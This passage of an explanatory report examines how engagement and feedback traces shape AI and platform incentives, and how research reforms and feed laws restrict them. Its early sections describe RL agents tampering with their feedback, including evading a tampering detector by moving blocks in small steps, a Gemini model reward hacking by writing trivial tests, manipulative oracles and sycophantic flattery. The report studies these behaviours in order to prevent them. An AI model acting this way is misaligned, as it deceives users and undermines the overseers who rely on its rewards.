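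A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the variable is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for some systems but hard to prove. In their example, the content that a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A system that only looks for interesting content would radicalise this user, even if it gained nothing from the change. Similarly, the summaries that undecided readers most like to cite could mislead them.

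### Feedback on a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of a system that can tamper with its own feedback. Suppose readers would normally rate an honest summary at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, but flattery puts them in a good mood that adds 0.6 to their next rating. The flattering summary then gets 1.1, which is higher than the honest summary's rating.

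With decoupled approval, the assistant picks two summaries independently, using the same policy. It shows the reader one and asks them to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. A good mood now raises the ratings of honest and flattering summaries equally. If the assistant picks each kind half the time, the mood adds 0.3 on average to both, so honest summaries get 1.1 and flattering ones 0.8.

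Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training step is then the same as it would be without tampering. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action may specifically raise the ratings of actions like itself.

For example, readers exposed to flattery might come to prefer it, adding 0.8 to the ratings of flattering summaries and nothing to those of honest ones. If the assistant flatters 10% of the time, flattering summaries average 0.58 and training still discourages them. If it flatters more than 37.5% of the time, they average more than 0.8 and training encourages them. Decoupling could therefore prevent flattery from becoming common but fail to remove it from a model that already flatters often.

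In the experiments, agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could tamper with the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
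| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate at which agents disturbed the blocks when they had nothing to gain by it. But much of the improvement came with the change from ordinary rewards to approval of one action at a time. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector missed.

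These figures are averages of only two training runs per method. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which was probably more reliable than a human supervisor would be. People may also find it harder to judge an action whose results they never see. This is a particular problem for traces, because a reader can't cite or edit a summary the assistant didn't show, so the company would have to request judgements instead.

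### Answers that earn a reward only when nobody reads them

Predictions can influence people too. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, and assume that it is clever enough to manipulate anyone who reads its answers. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, for example a forecast of a company's profit.
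2. Usually, the system shuts down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward for accuracy can be the negative of the squared error, which is highest on average when the oracle reports the expected outcome. Because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer, its best policy is to report the expected outcome for that case. Manipulating readers doesn't increase its reward, provided it can't manipulate the automatic system.

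Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a forecast of 10.5 would come true if people read it. The counterfactual oracle instead learned to forecast 6, which was correct when nobody read the forecast, but the profit was 7.8 when people did.

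This gap is the main objection to the design. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues that the answer describes the wrong world, since the person who asked always intended to read it. The alternative is a forecast that stays correct after people read it. But there may be several such forecasts, and choosing one is a way of influencing events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* would leave this choice to a separate component with explicit, audited criteria.

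The oracle also needs questions whose outcomes a machine can check. To ask whether a migraine treatment will work, the company would have to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurred. Later designs avoid real erasures. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictor what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world. These designs rely on the system's model of a situation that may never occur, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle learns from real cases in which nobody read the answer.

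### Tests on language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied the control-incentive test to systems that take several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each step separately, and the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the step leads to. The system then has no incentive to use one step to raise the reward for a later one.

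In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned a high reward even though its code often failed a better set of tests. Training with MONA produced better code but a lower reward.

For the research assistant, MONA could remove the incentive to win a reader's trust early in a conversation in order to get a thumbs-up later. It doesn't remove the incentive to flatter in a single answer, and its developers say it can't solve sycophancy. The longer-term incentive can also return if approval depends on results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced one of the original experiments, explains that the method becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as this dependence increases. This would happen if an overseer approved whatever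 had earned citations in the past week.

In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) study influence in the opposite direction, and try to stop users from pushing a model into answers it would not otherwise give. Their method compares the model's answer with the one it would give in a neutral context, without user pressure. On their own benchmark, the model resisted pressure and still changed its answer in response to real evidence in nearly all cases. They describe this result as an upper limit for cases where a neutral context can be constructed, and "not a claim of a deployed solution".

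Two other studies examined how models respond to incentives in their instructions or tasks. In *CogManip* (2026), goals such as steering the user towards an option or prolonging the conversation significantly changed the manipulation strategies of DeepSeek-V3.2, but had almost no effect on GPT-5.4. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives affected models' behaviour when they were built into the task, as in a bargaining game, but had little effect when the prompt merely stated them. A company therefore can't infer much if a model doesn't react to a sentence such as "you will be judged by citations". It would have to test the model in a task where citations help it.

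None of these experiments trained a language model with a path-specific objective that protected users' opinions, so the evidence for that method still comes from simple simulations.

### Which influence is legitimate?

All these methods require deciding which kinds of influence to remove, and a useful assistant has to change some minds. Suppose a reader wrongly believes the migraine drug is safe for infants. The assistant can write a summary that corrects this belief or one that doesn't address it. The correction persuades 90% of these readers. Readers cite the correcting summary 60% of the time if it persuades them and 20% of the time if it doesn't. They cite the other summary 50% of the time.

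With ordinary citation rewards, the correction scores 0.56, higher than the other summary. With a path-specific objective that holds the belief fixed, it scores only 0.20, while the other summary scores 0.50. This objective therefore keeps the assistant from gaining by correcting a dangerous mistake, as well as from gaining by one-sided persuasion.

The company could treat only some effects on a reader as delicate. Yang and Yeung distinguish evidence, which should change a model's answers, from pressure, phrasing and prestige, which should not. If the same distinction were applied to readers, the assistant could change a belief by reporting a trial but not by sounding confident. But the choice of which trials to report, and in what order, falls into both categories.

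People's preferences can change as well as their beliefs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points by his current standards when it shows him the first one. It gains 100 by his new standards for each later one, so converting him produces a net gain by the third step. Shortening the period over which the system collects rewards would prevent this, but not clickbait, which is rewarded immediately.

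Judging everything by a person's original preferences does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original preferences would push him into it and keep him there. An objective based on how his preferences would develop without the system, which Carroll and colleagues compare to the path-specific approach, can fail in the same way.

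Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. They also show that the same mathematical model can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the story attached to it, so the mathematics alone can't settle which influence is legitimate. For example, the numbers in Bob's case could equally describe someone who dislikes a subject at first and is later glad to have learned it.

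One of their own proposals allows influence only if the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system, under every set of preferences they could come to hold. In Bob's case, this allows the system to do nothing. The rule may work better for the research assistant, because readers who disagree about the drug can still agree that they want an accurate account of the trials. The company could ask readers about this before they see a summary and again some months later, although readers the assistant had misled might still be satisfied.

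## Which rules and laws restrict the use of traces, and do they work?

A company that adopts the controls described so far can later abandon them. Outside rules are harder to abandon, although some are not binding. Universities and research funders have signed agreements about citation counts, lawmakers have restricted the use of engagement data in children's feeds, and technology companies have made public promises about clicks and time spent. Most of the laws aim to protect people, and they protect the measurement only as a side effect, if at all.

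### What research reforms allow citation counts to do

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, is aimed mainly at the journal impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. DORA asks institutions not to use journal-based numbers to judge the quality of a paper or to make decisions about hiring, promotion and funding. A few highly cited papers can account for most of a journal's citations, so the average is a poor guide to any one paper.

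DORA doesn't recommend ending citation counts for individual papers. A promotion committee that ranked candidates by citations to their own work would go against DORA's advice that a paper's content matters more than metrics, but not against its main recommendation.

The Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks, Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, covers such cases more directly. Its ten principles include judging individual researchers by reading their work, using numbers only to support expert judgement, and letting researchers check the data about them. It also recommends reviewing indicators regularly, because people adapt to them.

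The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) has more force, since it guides the distribution of about £2 billion of research funding a year. In the 2021 exercise, expert panels graded papers and books for originality, significance and rigour. Eleven of the 34 subject panels, mostly in medicine and the natural sciences, could look at how often other papers had cited a submission. They could treat a high count as a sign of academic significance, but they could not treat a low count as proof that the work had none. No panel could use journal impact factors or rankings.

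In 2022, European research organisations agreed on a broader reform and formed the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) to carry it out. Members promise to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre, and to abandon "inappropriate" uses of journal impact factors and the h-index. The agreement allows "responsible" uses of numbers.

| Reform | Main restriction | What citation counts may still do | Who checks |
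|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | No journal metrics as a substitute for quality | Inform a judgement about a paper or person | Mainly the signatories themselves |
| Leiden Manifesto | Numbers may not replace expert judgement | Support that judgement, with allowance for field | Nobody |
| REF 2021 | No journal impact factors or rankings | Supplement the panel's reading in 11 subjects | The funding bodies that ran the exercise |
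| CoARA | No "inappropriate" use of metrics | Support peer review | Members, who publish their own action plans |

None of these is observe-only use in the strict sense, because a citation count may still affect someone's grade or promotion. They do give the count less weight and have a person consider it before a decision is made. Under Italy's promotion rules, by contrast, candidates normally had to pass numerical thresholds before the experts reviewed them.

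### Have the reforms changed behaviour?

There is more evidence about institutions' written rules than about how their committees decide. McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019) collected promotion and tenure documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. Documents from 23% of the universities, and 40% of the research-intensive ones, mentioned the journal impact factor or something close to it. Most of the universities that mentioned it supported its use in at least one document, and only a few urged caution. The impact factor was therefore still in some universities' official rules several years after DORA.

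That study can't show how much DORA achieved, because it has no comparable figures from before 2013. Comparing universities that signed with those that didn't would also be misleading, since the ones that signed may already have been losing interest in journal metrics. A committee can also remove the impact factor from its rules but still use it in decisions.

The REF has the same difficulty. Thelwall and colleagues (2023) compared provisional REF 2021 scores for about 96,000 articles with the average citation rates of the journals that published them. The correlation was positive in all 27 broad fields, ranging from 0.11 to 0.43. This could be because a journal's reputation influenced panel members or because the more cited journals publish somewhat better articles. An assessor who reads a published article can hardly avoid learning where it appeared.

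The REF's ban applies to its panels, not to the universities that choose what to submit. A department might use journal rankings to guess what a panel will like, which would give its staff a reason to aim for highly ranked journals even if no panel member looked at a ranking.

Voluntary principles are weakest when an institution wants to save money. In 2021, *Nature* reported a dispute at the University of Liverpool, which had used citation scores and research income to identify staff for possible redundancy. Specialists in research metrics objected, but the principles they appealed to had no legal force.

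### Peer judgement has biases of its own

Under these reforms, a committee that replaces citation counts with expert opinion may not judge any better, because experts, like citation counts, favour famous researchers. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent the same finance paper to many reviewers and varied only what they learned about its authors, a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

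Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020) used Italian data to compare citation indicators with peer review at the institutional level. In some fields, the indicators agreed with reviewers about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other. This supports using citations for broad comparisons, which would cost far less than peer review. But the agreement might not hold if funding depended on the indicators, because researchers would then have more reason to raise them.

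A panel could get some benefit from both expert judgment and citations by grading each paper before seeing its citation count. If the grade and the count differed greatly, another expert would read the paper without being told why it was being reviewed again. The count would affect which papers were read again but wouldn't be part of the grade. But panel members often know which papers in their field are famous, so their first grades wouldn't be fully independent of citations.

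### Feeds for children in New York and California

Lawmakers have been more willing to restrict the use of engagement data, at least for children. New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act became law in 2024. The state's attorney general issued the final rules in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027.

According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, an "addictive feed" is one that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based on information persistently associated with the user or their device, or on the user's past interactions with such posts, including on other platforms. A covered platform needs verifiable parental consent to give such a feed to anyone under 18. It also needs consent to send a minor notifications about the feed between midnight and 6 a.m.

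The exceptions allow a platform to answer a search, show material the user has expressly asked for, apply privacy and accessibility settings, and display private messages. It can also show posts from accounts the user follows in a set order, such as by date. According to a Mondaq summary of the rules, a platform may not deny minors access to its content because they or their parents refuse consent. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation.

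California's Assembly Bill 1709, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, is stricter but covers fewer children. According to the National Law Review, it bars platforms from giving anyone under 16 an "addictive feature", which includes personalised feeds, autoplay and anything else the attorney general adds by regulation. Children under 16 may keep an account without these features.

| | New York's SAFE for Kids Act | California's AB 1709 |
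|---|---|---|
| Starts | 25 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Protects | Under-18s | Under-16s |
| Can parents lift the restriction? | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per violation | $25,000 per affected minor if negligent, $50,000 if knowing |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general or local public prosecutors |

Under the Californian penalties, a platform that negligently gave personalised feeds to 10,000 children under 16 could owe up to $250 million, although courts must consider the platform's size, its efforts to comply and the severity of the violation.

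### The laws restrict what data may drive, not measurement

Under both laws' feed restrictions, a platform can't use a child's record to decide what that child sees next. Neither restriction stops it from recording how long a 15-year-old watches each video. Staff could still chart the figures or use them to spot a sudden rise in use at night, though other privacy laws may limit what the platform collects. This is quite close to observe-only use, but the restrictions block only one of the ways a trace can change a product.

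Suppose a platform shows its teenage users a feed in date order. It tests two layouts, one with larger pictures, and keeps the one that holds teenagers for longer. Neither layout personalises anything, so the feed would probably fall outside both definitions of an addictive feed, even though the platform chose the layout to increase time spent. California's attorney general could add features to the banned list, but platforms could still choose other designs by how long they hold teenagers.

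New York's rules require a measurement of engagement. Inside Privacy reports that they cover platforms where users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. The summary on Mondaq describes the threshold as 20% of "user traffic interactions", which could give a different result for a platform where people tap often but watch little. Either way, the threshold decides whether the law applies, so a platform near it has a reason to get below it. The platform could use such feeds less, as the law intends, or add other activities that keep people on the platform.

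Neither law had taken effect by late November 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how they affect children. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook users given a roughly chronological feed spent less time on the site but saw a larger share of untrustworthy content. A child's feed could differ, and New York's rules let platforms use other orders that don't depend on the child's data.

### Free speech

Courts may stop these laws before anyone can study them. California's earlier law, Senate Bill 976, requires parental consent before a platform gives a minor an addictive feed. The trade group NetChoice challenged it, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court let most of it stand. The court held that NetChoice could not bring the main claim about feeds on its members' behalf, because the answer might depend on how each company's algorithm works. But it blocked a rule that would have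 hidden like counts from minors by default. California therefore keeps, for now, its restriction on using traces to choose posts, but not its restriction on displaying them.

Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately. The companies argue that choosing and arranging posts is editorial judgement protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations argued in a brief that teenagers also have a right to receive other people's speech, and that recommendations help them find it (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied in October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

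The Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit will probably hear the SB 976 case in spring 2027. Google, Meta and TikTok also sued over AB 1709 on 4 November 2026. TikTok objects that a mother would have no right to allow her 15-year-old a personalised feed, even if she had reviewed the app, set a 30-minute daily limit and decided that the feed suited her child. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that no court had ruled on these challenges by 6 November.

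New York faces a similar case. NetChoice filed a complaint on 23 November, arguing that age checks would also burden the privacy of adults who want to keep a personalised feed (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). Courts have already blocked comparable laws in Arkansas, Louisiana, Ohio, Tennessee, Georgia and Texas, either permanently or during appeals, according to National Law Review's *Indiana Social Media Law Faces First Amendment Challenge*. Those laws differ in their details, and several rely heavily on age checks for opening an account, so the rulings are only a rough guide to how courts will treat a law about feeds.

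The speech argument is stronger against laws that interfere with content by telling a platform which posts to favour than against laws that restrict the data it uses. A platform forbidden from using a child's viewing time can still favour any post for any other reason. The companies reply that their selection is useful because of personal data, so restricting the data is hard to separate from restricting the selection.

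### The European Commission and TikTok

The European Union regulates addictive feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' mental wellbeing. No EU law defines an addictive feed, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out that the DSA has no explicit definition of addictive design, so the European Commission has to argue each case on its facts.

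In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act through infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Unusually, the Commission also objected that TikTok had not used some traces as warnings. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

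A TikTok spokesperson, quoted by Computer Weekly, called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means.

On 6 November the Commission announced a second preliminary finding, this time about TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), an AFP report, says the Commission suggested, among other changes, that TikTok stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommending videos, rely more on what users say they want, and test its algorithm regularly.

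Together, the two findings come close to a call for observe-only use of viewing time, in which TikTok would treat it as a possible sign of harm but would not use it to choose the next video. However, the Commission offered this as one example of a remedy and may accept something weaker. Explicit preferences have problems too. The Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button may not change the feed enough. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preferences reduced anger but may have made what people saw more one-sided.

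TikTok also rejected the second finding, calling the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can now examine the Commission's files and respond. If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Nine months after the first finding, the Commission had not made a final decision on addictive design.

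### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on the purpose and data use of AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, and required separate consent before they trained models on users' interactions. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and may word these duties differently.

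A ban on a design goal covers more than a ban on particular data, because it would also apply to a team that picks the version of a companion chatbot that lonely users find hardest to leave. But enforcing it requires proof of what the team intended, and a company could say that its goal was satisfaction and that dependence was an accident. The consent rule is easier to check against records, but it doesn't protect users who agree to the training.

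### Purpose limitation and deleted models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data of every kind. Under its purpose limitation principle, organisations must collect such data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, an organisation considers how closely it relates to the original one, the context in which the data was collected, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

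Suppose the research assistant's company stores a reader's corrections so that they can return to a draft. If the company later trains a model to predict that reader's edits, it must either show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one or find another legal basis, such as consent. It can't avoid this requirement by stating a vague purpose at the start. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities advised that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually not specific enough.

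The principle gives the company a legal reason to build the data controls discussed earlier, but it has the same gaps as other privacy rules. Readers can consent to training, and the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so the regulation would not stop the company from choosing the version with the lowest overall edit rate.

US regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered companies to destroy both the data they collected and the algorithms derived from it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data through a personality quiz.

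The Everalbum case is closer to AI training. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The company had also used some users' photos to develop its face-recognition technology. The 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos concerned and the models and algorithms developed with them. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

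Deleting a model removes what the company gained from the misuse. If a company had to delete only the photos, it could keep a model that had already learned from them. The threat of losing the model should therefore discourage improper training more than an order to delete data would. But compliance is hard to check from outside. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a later model learned from the deleted model's outputs.

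These cases also rested on deception or missing consent. None of them established a rule against training on clicks or approval, so a company that is honest with its users and trains a flattering chatbot on their thumbs-up ratings would not face a deletion order on the same grounds.

### Promises about time spent

Where no law applies, outsiders can rely only on what a company says it does. In an August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It also wrote that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

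Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how the company came to care about return visits. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them this was "controversial at the time" because staff had previously judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. His message linked to the goal of raising daily active users by 5%.

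The goal doesn't strictly contradict the promise. Someone who opens ChatGPT every morning, gets a correct answer in 30 seconds and leaves adds to daily users but hardly to time spent, so OpenAI could pursue the 5% goal without trying to lengthen conversations. But flattery can raise both numbers, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had done well partly because users were more likely to come back. A promise about one trace does little if the company sets a target for another that has many of the same errors.

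The word "optimise" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI could leave a trace out of every reward and still use it to pick a release or set a team's goals.

### Google and clicks

Such a question can stay open for years, as it did with Google's search engine. People who advise websites on search rankings long suspected that Google moved a page up when more people clicked on it, but Google's representatives discouraged the idea. In a public question-and-answer session in 2019, the Google analyst Gary Illyes dismissed theories about click-through rates and the time people spend on a page as "generally made up crap".

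The US government's antitrust case over Google's search business produced better evidence. In 2023 Pandu Nayak, a senior executive in Google's search division, testified about Navboost, a system that uses records of what people clicked for each query over the previous 13 months. He called it one of the important ranking signals. According to a 2016 internal presentation that became a trial exhibit, Google learned much about a document's quality from people's reactions to it.

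Illyes may have been rejecting only a simple rule that promotes a page whenever its click-through rate rises, not a system that learns from months of clicks by many users. But a website owner who relied on his answer would have wrongly concluded that clicks hardly mattered.

Google also had a legitimate reason not to confirm that clicks affect rankings. If it had, more people would have paid for fake clicks, making the signal less useful to everyone. Secrecy can therefore protect a trace from manipulation, but it also prevents the public from checking how the company uses it.

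### What an outsider can verify

An outsider can test whether a person's own data affects their feed. A researcher could create many pairs of accounts with a stated age of 15, follow the same people from both accounts in each pair, and linger on fitness videos when using only one of them. If fitness videos then make up 9% of that account's feed and 5% of the other's, and the gap persists across hundreds of pairs, the platform is personalising the feed. A regulator could use such a test to enforce New York's law.

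The test can't show how the platform chose its general ranking rules. If the platform promotes the videos that keep most teenagers watching longest, both accounts get the same videos and the difference is zero. Similarly, anyone can measure how often a version of ChatGPT flatters people, but its answers don't show whether OpenAI selected it for return visits, for users' ratings or for some unrelated improvement in coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned about the selection from employees.

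Official records could fill some of the gap, but current rules often require the wrong ones. In New York, platforms must keep test results for age checks for at least ten years and records of users' age status for at least five. The record-keeping duties that Inside Privacy lists cover age checks, not the data used by feeds.

The DSA requires more of very large platforms, which must state the main parameters of their recommendation systems, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to data about systemic risks. But the platforms write their own risk assessments. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) compares the reports for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 2023 to 2025. The Facebook and Instagram reports did not treat addictive design as a separate risk. TikTok's first report listed ten systemic risks but did not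 mention excessive use. TikTok added a category for online wellbeing in 2024, after the Commission had opened its investigation.

A more useful record would list every measure a company used in rewards, ranking, staff targets and release decisions, with the date of each decision. Auditors could compare it with the code and internal messages, and interview the people who made the decisions. The public wouldn't need to see the details, so the company could keep its defences against fake clicks secret. No law described here clearly requires such a record. Without one, the best evidence about how companies use traces has come from leaks, employees and testimony under oath.
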